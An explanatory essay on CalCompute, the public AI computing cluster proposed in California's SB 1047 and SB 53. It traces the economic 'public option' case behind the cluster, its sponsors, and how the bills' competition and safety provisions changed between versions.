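# CalCompute as a public option for AI: the economic case inside California's SB 1047

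## What was CalCompute, and how did it come to be in an AI safety bill?

CalCompute is a plan for a large, publicly owned cluster of linked computers in California. It would let researchers, startups and community groups build artificial intelligence (AI) models at low cost. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, put it into Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Most of that bill aimed instead to make developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, Wiener included CalCompute in a milder safety bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. As of December 2026, the cluster is still only a proposal.

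### Compute and what it costs

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI models, supplied by specialized chips in data centers. To train a model, developers run it repeatedly on examples while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation. SB 1047 used two measures that are easy to confuse, total FLOP for the size of a training run and FLOP per second for the speed of a cluster.

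The bill's safety duties began with models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. The late version of the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP per second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a regulated model. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed; at 40 percent of it, the same job would take 29 days.

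As of spring 2024, the largest training runs had used about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the bill's threshold, according to a statement by Wiener in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). He said the bill counts FLOP because a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, though its performance on any single task is harder to predict.

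That regularity is also why training is so expensive, since a company that wants the best model has to keep buying more compute. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Costs rise more slowly than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Chips and staff are the largest expenses. Electricity is a few percent of the total, even though the biggest AI data centers now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes.

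The price of a single training run also understates the cost of competing. Before the final run, a company pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models.

Hardly any university can spend on this scale. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited a *Washington Post* article reporting that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all of its work. According to a Stanford count in the same article, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three. Those who cannot buy chips can rent computing power, and the largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and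 Google.

### What the bill contained

CalCompute would have added a public provider of computing power alongside the private ones, a kind of policy known as a public option. The legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott define a public option as a government program that offers an important service at a reasonable price while private sellers continue to offer the same service. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* adopts their definition.

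In the bill's late version, CalCompute was to be a fully publicly owned and hosted cloud platform, with staff to run it and to train and support its users. A consortium of academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would first draw up a framework covering what the computing cluster would cost, who would govern it and how to decide which projects could use it. The consortium was to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California. The bill set no size or budget for the cluster. Even if the bill became law, the CalCompute provisions would not take effect without an appropriation, which the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines as money made available to a specific entity for a specific purpose.

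The rest of SB 1047 concerned catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass casualties or very large damage, or helps someone else cause them. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that commits what would be serious crimes with little human oversight. SB 53 instead sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Neither definition depends on the belief that AI will rebel against people. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 for one of its co-sponsors, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the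 dangers could be comparatively banal, such as AI that helps hackers or foreign states take down infrastructure.

The safety duties fell mainly on the developers of "covered models". In the late version of the bill, these were chiefly models that passed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish it with any sensitive parts blacked out. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also faced yearly outside audits from 2026 and had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. The bill also legally protected employees who reported dangers. Companies that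 operate computing clusters had to record who was renting enough compute to train a covered model, and for what purpose.

A cluster for startups and community groups looks out of place on that list. When the Judiciary Committee's staff explained the bill to senators in April 2024, they put the cluster under a separate heading, "Responding to market dynamics", along with a requirement that model developers and cluster operators publish their prices and not discriminate unlawfully between customers. The bill had an economic part from the day Wiener introduced it, and its backers help explain why.

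### The three co-sponsors

In the United States Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the sponsor, as the California State Senate defines the term, is the legislator, private individual or group that develops the bill and advocates its passage. In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, LeBov and Micheli (2023) warn lobbyists that a client's sponsorship makes the bill their responsibility, and that they will in effect work as an extension of the legislator's staff. Three organizations sponsored SB 1047, and they had come to AI by very different routes.

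The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit that works on what it calls societal-scale risks from AI. The Center is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Action Fund's listed policy priorities include compute security, preventing malicious uses of AI and American leadership in chip manufacturing, but not reducing market concentration. Its parent organization runs a compute cluster for safety researchers, so the Action Fund must have been familiar with the idea of lending out machines for a public purpose.

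Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms, according to The Hindu. The group began as a network of unpaid students. Revanur said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that volunteer energy was hard to turn into results, and that the group moved on to uniting people who already had a stake in AI policy, including Hollywood actors, conservative family groups and AI safety researchers. She now describes its aim as building political power for AI safety. By the time of SB 1047, the group was lobbying for testing and security rules on models that cost $100 million or more.

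Of the three, Economic Security California Action had the least to do with AI. It belongs to the network of the Economic Security Project, which started in 2016, when more than 100 entrepreneurs, activists, researchers and philanthropists signed on to promote direct cash payments to Americans, according to the project's *Timeline*. Its first cause was guaranteed income, which is regular cash that people may spend as they like. The Economic Security Project helped fund the best-known trial, in Stockton, California, where 125 residents of neighborhoods at or below the city's median household income received an unconditional monthly stipend starting in February 2019. KQED's *Like Being Able to Breathe* reports that independent researchers who studied the first year found that full-time employment rose among the recipients and that their finances and health improved. The organization also campaigned,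 in California and in Washington, for larger tax credits for low-income families.

The Economic Security Project's second cause was antimonopoly, the view that concentrated private economic power is a harm in itself and that governments should limit it by law or by public provision. In 2019 Chris Hughes, who co-founded the organization and, earlier, Facebook, called for Facebook to be broken up, and a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund followed. Public options are another remedy for concentration, and the organization backed several. It championed Direct File, a free Internal Revenue Service tax-filing service that competed with commercial software. In *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, it holds up CalRx, through which California supplies affordable medicines in a market that private manufacturers dominate. CalCompute applies the same approach to computing power.

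On January 30, 2024, eight days before SB 1047 appeared, the Economic Security Project (2024) announced its California affiliate, led by Teri Olle. The new group's agenda for the year included AI in the public interest, antitrust, guaranteed income and tax reform. Its press release on the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with CalCompute and presented safety testing as an addition to it. The statements from the two other co-sponsors that the Judiciary Committee quoted in April instead concern dangerous capabilities, testing and cybersecurity, and do not mention CalCompute.

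None of this proves who first proposed the cluster, but the economic group most likely brought it into the bill, since it closely fits that group's earlier work and the safety groups said little about it. Wiener presented the bill's two halves as one project. He said CalCompute would "help align" large-scale AI systems with the values and needs of Californians by letting startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing them. He was using "align" in a civic sense, to refer to who takes part in building these systems, whereas safety researchers use it for the technical problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

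### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The main dates are these:

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- August 28, 2024: The State Assembly passes the bill, an event that the co-sponsor welcomed in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024).
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes it. The three co-sponsors respond the same day with a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).
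- September 2025: The legislature passes SB 53, again with CalCompute in it. Encode and Economic Security California Action are co-sponsors once more, and the Secure AI Project has replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after the veto, and calls it a law that will both boost innovation and protect public safety, in the words of the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
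- January 1, 2027: A report on the framework for CalCompute is due. An independent consortium is preparing it, because the state budget left the project out, as described in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

CalCompute went through the legislature twice as part of a safety bill, and both times the bill addressed two different worries. Some people fear what the most powerful models could do, so they want fewer of them built carelessly and want the state to know who is building them. Others worry that a few companies will own the technology and want many more people to have access to the computing power behind it. Can one bill restrain the most powerful AI and also give more people the means to build it?

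## Why did economic advocates call CalCompute a public option?

Calling CalCompute a public option placed it among the remedies that Economic Security California Action and its parent, the Economic Security Project, already favored for concentrated markets. The term was also reassuring because it let the advocates challenge the largest technology companies without proposing to take them over.

### The argument, step by step

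Natalie Foster, the Economic Security Project's president and co-founder, gave the fullest version of the case in January 2025, a few months after the veto, in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. Reduced to premises, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can build advanced AI without enormous computing power, so compute is essential infrastructure.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply of it.
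3. Their dominance keeps smaller companies and researchers out, and steers AI toward whatever makes money.
4. American governments have corrected such imbalances before by providing a service themselves.
5. So California should own a cluster and open it to people who cannot afford the private ones.

Given the cost of training, compute seems essential, at least for the most powerful models, but plenty of useful research needs far less of it.

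The advocates' claim about dominance is less settled than it looks because they applied it to two different markets. In a press release on February 8, 2024, Economic Security California Action quoted its director, Teri Olle, on an "AI market" controlled by a few corporate actors. A day later, in ABC 10 Sacramento's *State lawmaker proposes publicly owned ‘CalCompute’ for AI innovation* (2024), Olle said that for-profit companies ran and made the decisions about nearly all the computing behind large models. Both remarks are mostly about who builds AI, whereas Foster's three companies dominate the business of renting out computing power. Google is a leader in both markets, but OpenAI was a customer of Microsoft's cloud, and SB 1047's safety duties would probably have covered OpenAI's next models. Weakening the cloud companies would therefore not necessarily restrain the developers that most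 worried the safety groups.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that dominant firms shut out newcomers, and there is little evidence for it. In Politico's *How States Can Keep Big Tech from Dominating AI* (2024), Foster and the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman warned that the biggest companies can charge high prices or favor their own products over those of rivals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) had published a similar list of possible abuses four months before the bill. Both predict what dominant firms could do, but neither shows that cloud companies overcharge AI startups. A startup might instead be shut out because chips and electricity cost so much that it could not afford a large training run even if the cloud companies made no profit.

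If cloud companies are charging inflated prices, a public cluster can undercut them and still cover its costs, but if computing is just expensive, the cluster will need an ongoing subsidy. Foster and Sitaraman seem to have expected at least some subsidy, since they wrote that researchers and students probably could not pay commercial prices and that CalCompute would need a lot more funding.

The claim that dominance steers AI toward profit also blames market concentration for an effect of the profit motive. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) points out that technology companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, while far less effort has gone into improving veterans' benefits. That complaint is fair, but ten competing cloud companies would also choose the most profitable work. Olle's remarks to ABC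 10 conflated the two problems, moving from "for-profit commercial companies" to "corporate concentration" in consecutive sentences.

Someone could accept all of this and still not think the state should own the machines. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss several other remedies for the same concentration, including rules that make cloud companies treat all customers alike and bans on owning businesses at more than one level of the supply chain. If access were the only problem, California could give researchers vouchers to spend at Amazon. Narechania and Sitaraman object to that kind of arrangement when discussing the National AI Research Resource, a federal plan to supply researchers with compute. They argue that if the government merely buys time from the dominant clouds, it will entrench them further. The case for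 public ownership therefore depends on wanting to stop strengthening the largest companies as well as to help the people they leave out.

### How the wording changed

The advocates' first press release did not use the phrase "public option" or name the three companies. Two days before the veto of SB 1047, Olle discussed the cluster on Computer Says Maybe's podcast episode *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?* (2024). The program's description of the episode called the cluster a "public library for compute". By the time SB 53 passed, the advocates routinely used the phrase "public option" and named the three companies, as in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) and, two weeks later, the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025).

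| Date | Text | Term for CalCompute | Who holds the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 8, 2024 | Economic Security California Action, press release | "public cloud computing cluster" | "a handful of corporate actors" |
| February 9, 2024 | ABC 10 Sacramento, Olle's remarks | "publicly owned-and-operated" cluster | for-profit companies |
| March 13, 2024 | Politico, op-ed | a kind of "public option" | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
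| September 27, 2024 | Computer Says Maybe, episode description | "state owned public cloud cluster" | no company named |
| January 2025 | CalMatters, Foster's essay | "public option" | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| September 13, 2025 | Economic Security California Action, press release | "world-leading public option" | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| September 29, 2025 | Economic Security Project, press release | "public option" | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |

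The phrase and the three names were in use by March 2024, five weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. They appeared in an op-ed that Foster wrote with Sitaraman, a co-author of the standard book on public options.

The new term avoided the ambiguity of "public cloud", the phrase used in the headline of the first press release. In the computing industry, a public cloud usually means a commercial service open to any paying customer, such as Amazon Web Services. Sitaraman and Pascal explain this in a footnote because the same ambiguity runs through the federal legislation. It is unclear whether this is why the advocates changed their wording.

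Their claims for the cluster also grew bolder. In March 2024 Foster and Sitaraman wrote that CalCompute could eventually add "a little competition" to the cloud business, if it had enough scale and money. In September 2025 the two organizations wrote that it would disrupt the concentration of AI infrastructure and "dilute this concentrated market". Nothing had happened in between to justify the stronger claim. Olle welcomed the signing of SB 53 as an investment in computing power, although the state had still not set aside the money the cluster depended on.

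### Where the idea came from

Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, a law professor at Yale, published *The Public Option* in 2019. At the time, most Americans knew the phrase from the fight over the Affordable Care Act, when some Democrats wanted a government health plan that people could choose instead of private insurance. Sitaraman and Alstott applied it more widely, to public schools, swimming pools and libraries. They argued against several decades of policy in which governments had preferred vouchers, tax breaks and privatization.

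Sitaraman then applied the idea to AI. By October 2023, he had a draft of an article with Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, and that November he told a United States Senate forum that three firms dominated cloud computing. The article divides the AI supply chain into four layers (hardware, cloud computing, models and applications) and argues that the lower layers are highly concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a public option puts pressure on private sellers by giving customers an alternative if prices rise or service gets worse, while private competition keeps the public provider from getting lazy. Their example of competition at work illustrates the second effect. A 1977 study of Minneapolis found that the city's garbage collection became more productive once it faced competition from private collectors.

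Narechania and Sitaraman wrote that a public option for cloud computing would "marginally increase competition" and help keep compute affordable for researchers whose goals differ from those of private firms. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later essay collection, Alstott and Sitaraman call public options one tool among many and sometimes the wrong one. A public service can come to seem second-class if only people without political power use it, and outsourcing to private contractors can undermine it.

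The scholars and the advocates worked closely together. The Economic Security Project publicized the antimonopoly article when it came out. In October 2024, about 30 people met in Washington to plan public AI infrastructure, building on the Vanderbilt group's work, according to the Economic Security Project's *Designing a Public AI Workshop* (2024). Sitaraman and Parek thank Olle for contributing to their 2025 paper, which grew out of a conference that the organization co-hosted. In the CalMatters essay, Foster pointed readers to the expertise of Sitaraman, Foster's own co-author. Because of these ties, the scholarship should not count as independent support for the advocates' case, though they don't make it wrong.

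### Highways, mail, broadband and libraries

The advocates' claim that public provision has worked before depends on comparisons, and some of these are much better than others.

Foster called compute the highway system of the AI revolution. The comparison fits in that compute is expensive to build and many other activities depend on it. But highways fail as a precedent for a public option because governments run nearly all of them and drivers rarely have a private alternative. Williamson made the same objection in *Public Futility*, a review of the 2019 book, whose treatment of roads, canals and railways seemed to stretch the term "public option" past any useful meaning. Roads also keep their value far longer than AI chips, which newer chips soon outperform.

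The cloud companies are more like railroads. Sitaraman and Pascal recall that American law barred railroads from owning companies whose goods traveled on their tracks, such as coal companies, because a railroad would favor its own coal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft likewise rent computing power to companies that compete with their own AI products. But the law restricted what railroads could own, so the precedent is a better argument for regulating the cloud companies than for building a public cloud.

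The Postal Service, which operates alongside UPS and FedEx, fits the definition of a public option almost perfectly. Mark Schmitt, reviewing the 2019 book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, counts it among the public options that provide a cheap, basic service next to more customized private ones. Anyone can mail a parcel, but CalCompute's managers would have to choose among projects. A basic service would also be of limited use to a startup that wants to train an advanced model, because the startup would need many of the same expensive chips that the leading companies are buying.

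Vanderbilt Law School's *Public options can strengthen society* describes public options as universal as well as affordable. The label "public option" therefore doesn't fit a computing cluster that rations its time by application, which is closer to a research grant.

Broadband is the advocates' best example of a public seller competing with private ones. Chattanooga, Tennessee, has a city-owned electric utility, founded in 1935, that also sells internet service. In Fast Company's *From childcare to broadband, public options could reshape the U.S. economy* (2024), the Economic Security Project credits the utility with fast service at competitive prices and reports that it reaches 70 percent of the city's electricity users. The group's *Public Options for America Show a Way Forward* estimates the service's value to residents at more than $2.69 billion over ten years.

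Chattanooga's success would be hard to repeat in cloud computing, though. The utility already had customers and a local electricity network, and needed to win over only one city. Cloud companies sell to customers everywhere, so a single state's cluster would start with a tiny share of the market. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubts that public competition is good even for broadband. Its *Broadband Myths* concedes that private companies may cut prices or raise speeds in response, but argues that they then invest less in new technology and upkeep. The LPE Project's *Enriching the Narrative Economics of Public Options* instead criticizes the Chattanooga story for focusing on consumers and omitting how the public utility's workers fare compared with unionized workers at AT&T.

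The podcast introduced the comparison to libraries. Unlike the other comparisons, it captures the way a library gives people the means to pursue their own purposes, with staff to help. SB 1047 likewise provided for staff to train and support CalCompute's users. But a library can lend the same book hundreds of times, while an hour on a chip can be used only once. People also don't value libraries mainly for lowering the price of books. The podcast's description raised a more basic doubt, one people don't have about books, by asking whether more compute is "really what we want right now".

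New Deal electricity may be a better precedent than any of these. The Fast Company op-ed mentions the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and credits Franklin Roosevelt with using public power to curb high prices. A public option can serve as a yardstick for judging other providers, as Alstott and Sitaraman note. If CalCompute published its costs, the state would have some idea of what computing power ought to cost, even if CalCompute won few customers from Amazon. But if CalCompute were small, it might pay more for its chips than Amazon does, and its costs would then make Amazon's prices look better than they are.

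### Four aims for one cluster

The advocates wanted CalCompute to widen access, put pressure on private sellers, support research in the public interest and bring AI under democratic control. They moved between these aims as if one cluster would serve them all. Suzanne Kahn is more careful in the Roosevelt Institute's guide to public options, where she treats individual access, public value and accountability as separate goals that call for different designs.

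To widen access, CalCompute would divide its computing time among many users and charge them little or nothing. Foster wanted it to serve entrepreneurs "currently priced out of the market". But serving people who cannot afford Amazon's prices would take no business away from Amazon. CalCompute would put pressure on the cloud companies only if it were large and reliable enough to attract customers who can already pay them. Money spent on serving those customers would not be available for users such as graduate students.

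Sitaraman and Pascal suggest that even a closed public system could put some pressure on private contractors. They argue that contractors have to offer better terms when they know the government can turn them down and do its own AI work. This is plausible for a large buyer such as the federal government, but it applies less to a cluster for startups and community groups.

To support public-interest research, someone has to decide that a project on disaster response, one of the uses in the 2024 press release, deserves machine time more than a startup's shopping assistant does. Yet the same press release also included promises to boost innovation and, from Wiener, to promote the growth of the AI industry. A startup might do valuable work on the cluster and then sell itself to Google, which could count as a success under one aim but not the other.

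Democratic control is the vaguest of the four. Public ownership gives elected officials some say over the machines, but users would still decide what to build with them, within the managers' rules. The Politico op-ed predicted that a consortium of universities and research labs would run the cluster, which would leave most voters with only indirect influence over its decisions. Kahn warns that a corrupt administration can use a public option to enrich itself between elections, and recommends accountability mechanisms that outlast any one government. Williamson doubts that choice provides much accountability either, because people often cannot judge complicated services and large companies will try to undermine a public rival instead of competing with it fairly.

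### Would public-minded AI be a safeguard?

One of Olle's arguments connected the economic and safety halves of SB 1047. In the February 2024 press release, Olle said that AI developed to serve the public, rather than to dominate a market, could not rely on the practices corporations have used to gain power and profit, and "would function as a safeguard against such abuse".

Olle was referring to corporate abuse, not cyberattacks or biological weapons. The most natural reading is that a developer with no need to dominate a market has less reason to exploit people, and that the public gains an alternative to the companies that do. This argument makes sense for a university lab but is weaker for startups, which the same press release counted among CalCompute's users. A startup that rents publicly owned chips still has a profit motive because its investors expect a return.

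By September 2025 Olle was claiming more broadly that when a few giants control a market, "innovation and public safety are at risk". Olle did not explain in that statement how concentration endangers safety. Narechania and Sitaraman offer a partial explanation, suggesting that some worries about AI, such as bias and privacy, may partly result from market structure. This is plausible for privacy, since customers who dislike a company's conduct need a competitor to switch to. The argument seems weaker for catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would not be customers and more competition might even tempt companies to release models sooner.

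In a paper published on September 27, 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal directly connect the public option to catastrophic risk. They argue that private companies invest too little in AI safety because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. They conclude that the government needs its own computing power so that public employees and independent nonprofit researchers can build and test advanced models. If a dangerously capable model emerges, they would rather accountable public officials encounter it first, in a closed and classified facility. They reason that companies have commercial reasons to release a model too early, while the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. They acknowledge that the government has also abused its powers, including by spying on civil rights leaders, and they want strict privacy rules and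 independent oversight.

Lockwood (2024), who works on AI infrastructure, responded skeptically to the paper in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood complained that most position papers on the government's role in AI take the government's perspective, and often misunderstand the industry or rely on ideas six months out of date.

Only part of Sitaraman and Pascal's argument applies to California. CalCompute could supply the computing power that academics need to test models for dangerous abilities but can seldom afford. The argument about containment counts against CalCompute, which was meant to widen access, because a classified federal laboratory protects the public by excluding nearly everyone.

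SB 1047's safety duties depended on the scale of training, so even a well-intentioned nonprofit would have had to take the same precautions as a for-profit developer.

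## What did the bills provide for competition and for safety?

SB 1047 originally included a pricing rule for anyone who sold access to a covered model or a big computing cluster. The rule would have affected the large cloud companies more directly than CalCompute would have, and it did not depend on an appropriation. Legislators removed it before they passed the bill. They kept CalCompute but replaced the instruction to create a cluster with an instruction to write a report about one.

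The table compares SB 1047 as introduced on February 7, 2024, SB 1047 as both houses passed it that August (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and SB 53 as Newsom signed it (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
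| Who works on CalCompute | Consultants | 14-member consortium | 14-member consortium |
| Their task | "To create" it | Design a framework | Design a framework |
| Preferred host | None | University of California | University of California |
| Deadline | None, but yearly reports | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Appropriation needed | In a budget act | In a budget act | In a budget act "or other measure" |
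| Pricing rule | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator monitors AI markets | Yes | No | No |
| Cluster operators identify customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes, with exemptions | Yes | No |

### How CalCompute became a report

The first text required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants from national laboratories, public universities, and professional associations or the private sector. The consultants had to produce a plan that incorporated seven considerations and then create the cluster, though the text set no completion date. Under both later texts, a consortium within the Government Operations Agency designs a framework and the agency sends it to the legislature, but nobody has to build anything. SB 53 dissolves the consortium after the agency submits the report.

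CalCompute's purpose also changed. The first text gave it a "primary focus" that combined research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models with "fostering equitable innovation", without ranking the two. Neither bill came closer than this to giving the cluster both a safety purpose and an economic one.

The later texts call for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and require the framework, at a minimum, to foster research and innovation that benefits the public and to widen access to computing power. Neither requirement involves safety research, so a cluster that served only cancer researchers and small startups would meet both.

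Wiener still used the old description, telling committees in April and September 2025 that the cluster would conduct research into the safe and secure deployment of large models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025) presented the cluster as a way to counter unequal access to AI infrastructure, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) described it as support for AI research and safety testing. The enacted text allows either purpose, so the consortium would have to choose.

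The required contents of the plan also changed, and each side lost something. The consultants were to study "dominant cloud providers", how much computing power each one had, and how they priced it. They were also to design a process for judging what projects on the cluster might lead to and for reducing any harm. Both instructions are missing from the later texts, along with one to assess what computing capacity the state could call on in an emergency. Besides cost, governance and the choice of projects, the later reports must cover:

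- California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure
- possible sources of funding
- the state's technology workforce
- any proposed deals with companies or other private bodies
- how to give priority to current public employees

This list is more practical, and its questions about cost and governance badly needed asking. A consortium could still choose to study market dominance or dangerous uses, but it wouldn't have to.

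The later texts require only "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster within the University of California, probably because California's constitution entrusts the university to a board of regents and limits the legislature's control over it.

The university could also accept private donations for the cluster. The first text had given that permission to the Department of Technology. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported that version of the bill but warned that the money would likely come from the companies the bill regulated, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2024. The Institute asked for limits on donors' influence. The later texts set no such limits, though they do require a detailed account of any proposed partnership with a company.

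SB 53 put these provisions into section 11546.8 of the Government Code with a few changes. SB 1047 listed the groups from which officials could choose the 14 members but did not guarantee any group a seat. SB 53 reserves four seats for universities and national laboratories, three for organized labor, three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups, and four for technical experts. The Secretary of Government Operations picks eight of the 14 members under both bills. Members serve without pay.

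Without an appropriation, the official consortium does not exist and the 2027 deadline binds nobody.

CalCompute also became less prominent within SB 53 as the bill grew. In March 2025 the bill contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and its subject line began with "CalCompute". By September most of the bill concerned transparency by large developers, and the subject line no longer mentioned CalCompute. SB 1047's opening findings had said that the state should help make computing power accessible to academic researchers and startups. None of SB 53's 16 findings mentions access to computing power, though one says that transparency can advance competition.

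### The pricing rule

Section 22605 of the introduced bill set a pricing rule for developers who sold commercial access to a covered model and for companies that operated clusters above the bill's size threshold. Each had to publish a uniform price list for a given quality and quantity of access. The rule also banned "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in deciding prices or access.

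Suppose a cloud company owns part of an AI lab and rents chips to it at half the usual price, but charges an unrelated startup the full price for the same amount. Under a uniform price list, the startup could have demanded the lab's rate. Bulk discounts would probably have been legal if every buyer of the same quantity could get them.

Economic Security California Action wanted the pricing rule because Amazon, Google and Microsoft owned businesses both upstream and downstream, which it said let them favor some competitors over others, according to a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Wiener gave a similar reason, saying that startups should have the same opportunities as larger companies. A public cluster would have given startups another source of computing power, while the pricing rule addressed the favoritism itself.

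Requiring uniform, public prices would not necessarily have made computing cheaper. A seller could charge every customer the same high price, and when a few large sellers dominate a market, public price lists can help them match one another's prices.

The drafting was also poor. The ban on "unlawful" discrimination added little, because it covered only what other laws already forbade. The bill did not define "noncompetitive activity". The clause on clusters made their prices subject to "the developer's terms of service", although a cluster operator need not be a developer. The drafters appear to have copied the clause on models without changing the word "developer".

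The bill capped civil penalties at a percentage of the cost of developing the covered model. That makes sense for a developer that skips its safety tests, but it gives a court little guidance when a cloud company overcharges a customer. A court could also have awarded damages to "persons aggrieved", which might have helped an overcharged startup.

By March 20, 2024, the rule had an exception that let cluster operators give free, discounted or preferential access to public bodies and academic institutions, or for noncommercial research. Without it, a cloud company that donated computing time to a university laboratory might have broken the law. The exception did not cover startups. In the committee's summary, it also did not cover model developers, who might want to give outside researchers cheap access for testing.

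The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times and removed the rule in one of the last nine rounds, between April 8 and August 22. The section numbers in the final version skip from 22604 to 22606. Neither that version nor its official digest explains the removal. The drafting problems are one plausible reason, and lobbying, which reshaped other parts of the bill, is another. SB 53 did not restore the rule.

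After that provision was removed, CalCompute was the only part of SB 1047 that addressed concentration in cloud computing, and it placed no obligation on any cloud company.

### A regulator for markets as well as safety

The introduced bill would have created a fee-funded Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology. Its tasks would have included monitoring both the safety risks of AI development and "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models". The division would have had no power to break up a company or set prices, but it could have advised the Attorney General about violations of the bill, including violations of the pricing rule.

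Two of its other tasks also had an economic side. It was to run confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It was also to appoint a committee on open-source AI to advise on incentives, such as tax credits, for open-source models too small to fall under the safety duties.

The final bill replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and dropped all three tasks. It reserved seats for people with expertise in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity, and for members of the open-source community and the AI industry, but none for an economist or a competition lawyer. The board's main power was to approve regulations and guidance on which models the bill covered, how auditors should check them and how to prevent critical harms. SB 53 has no such board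 and no provision for monitoring markets. Under it, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year.

### Protocols and shutdowns

The safety duties began as a test that some developers could pass before training. A developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that its model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it made what the bill called a "positive safety determination", which it had to certify under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

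A developer could also make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that had already passed. This shortcut would have helped newcomers, because a company behind the frontier could rely on a leader's result instead of proving the same thing again.

Developers that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow official and industry guidance, and write a safety protocol. They could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

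The final version removed both the test and the ban on starting training. It required every developer of a covered model to meet the remaining duties and take "reasonable care" against critical harm. The ban on unreasonable risk applied only to releasing the model or using it for something other than training and testing.

The final text also made the shutdown duty easier to meet by limiting it to training runs, models and modified versions that the developer controlled. A company that released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would not have needed a way to switch off other people's copies. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

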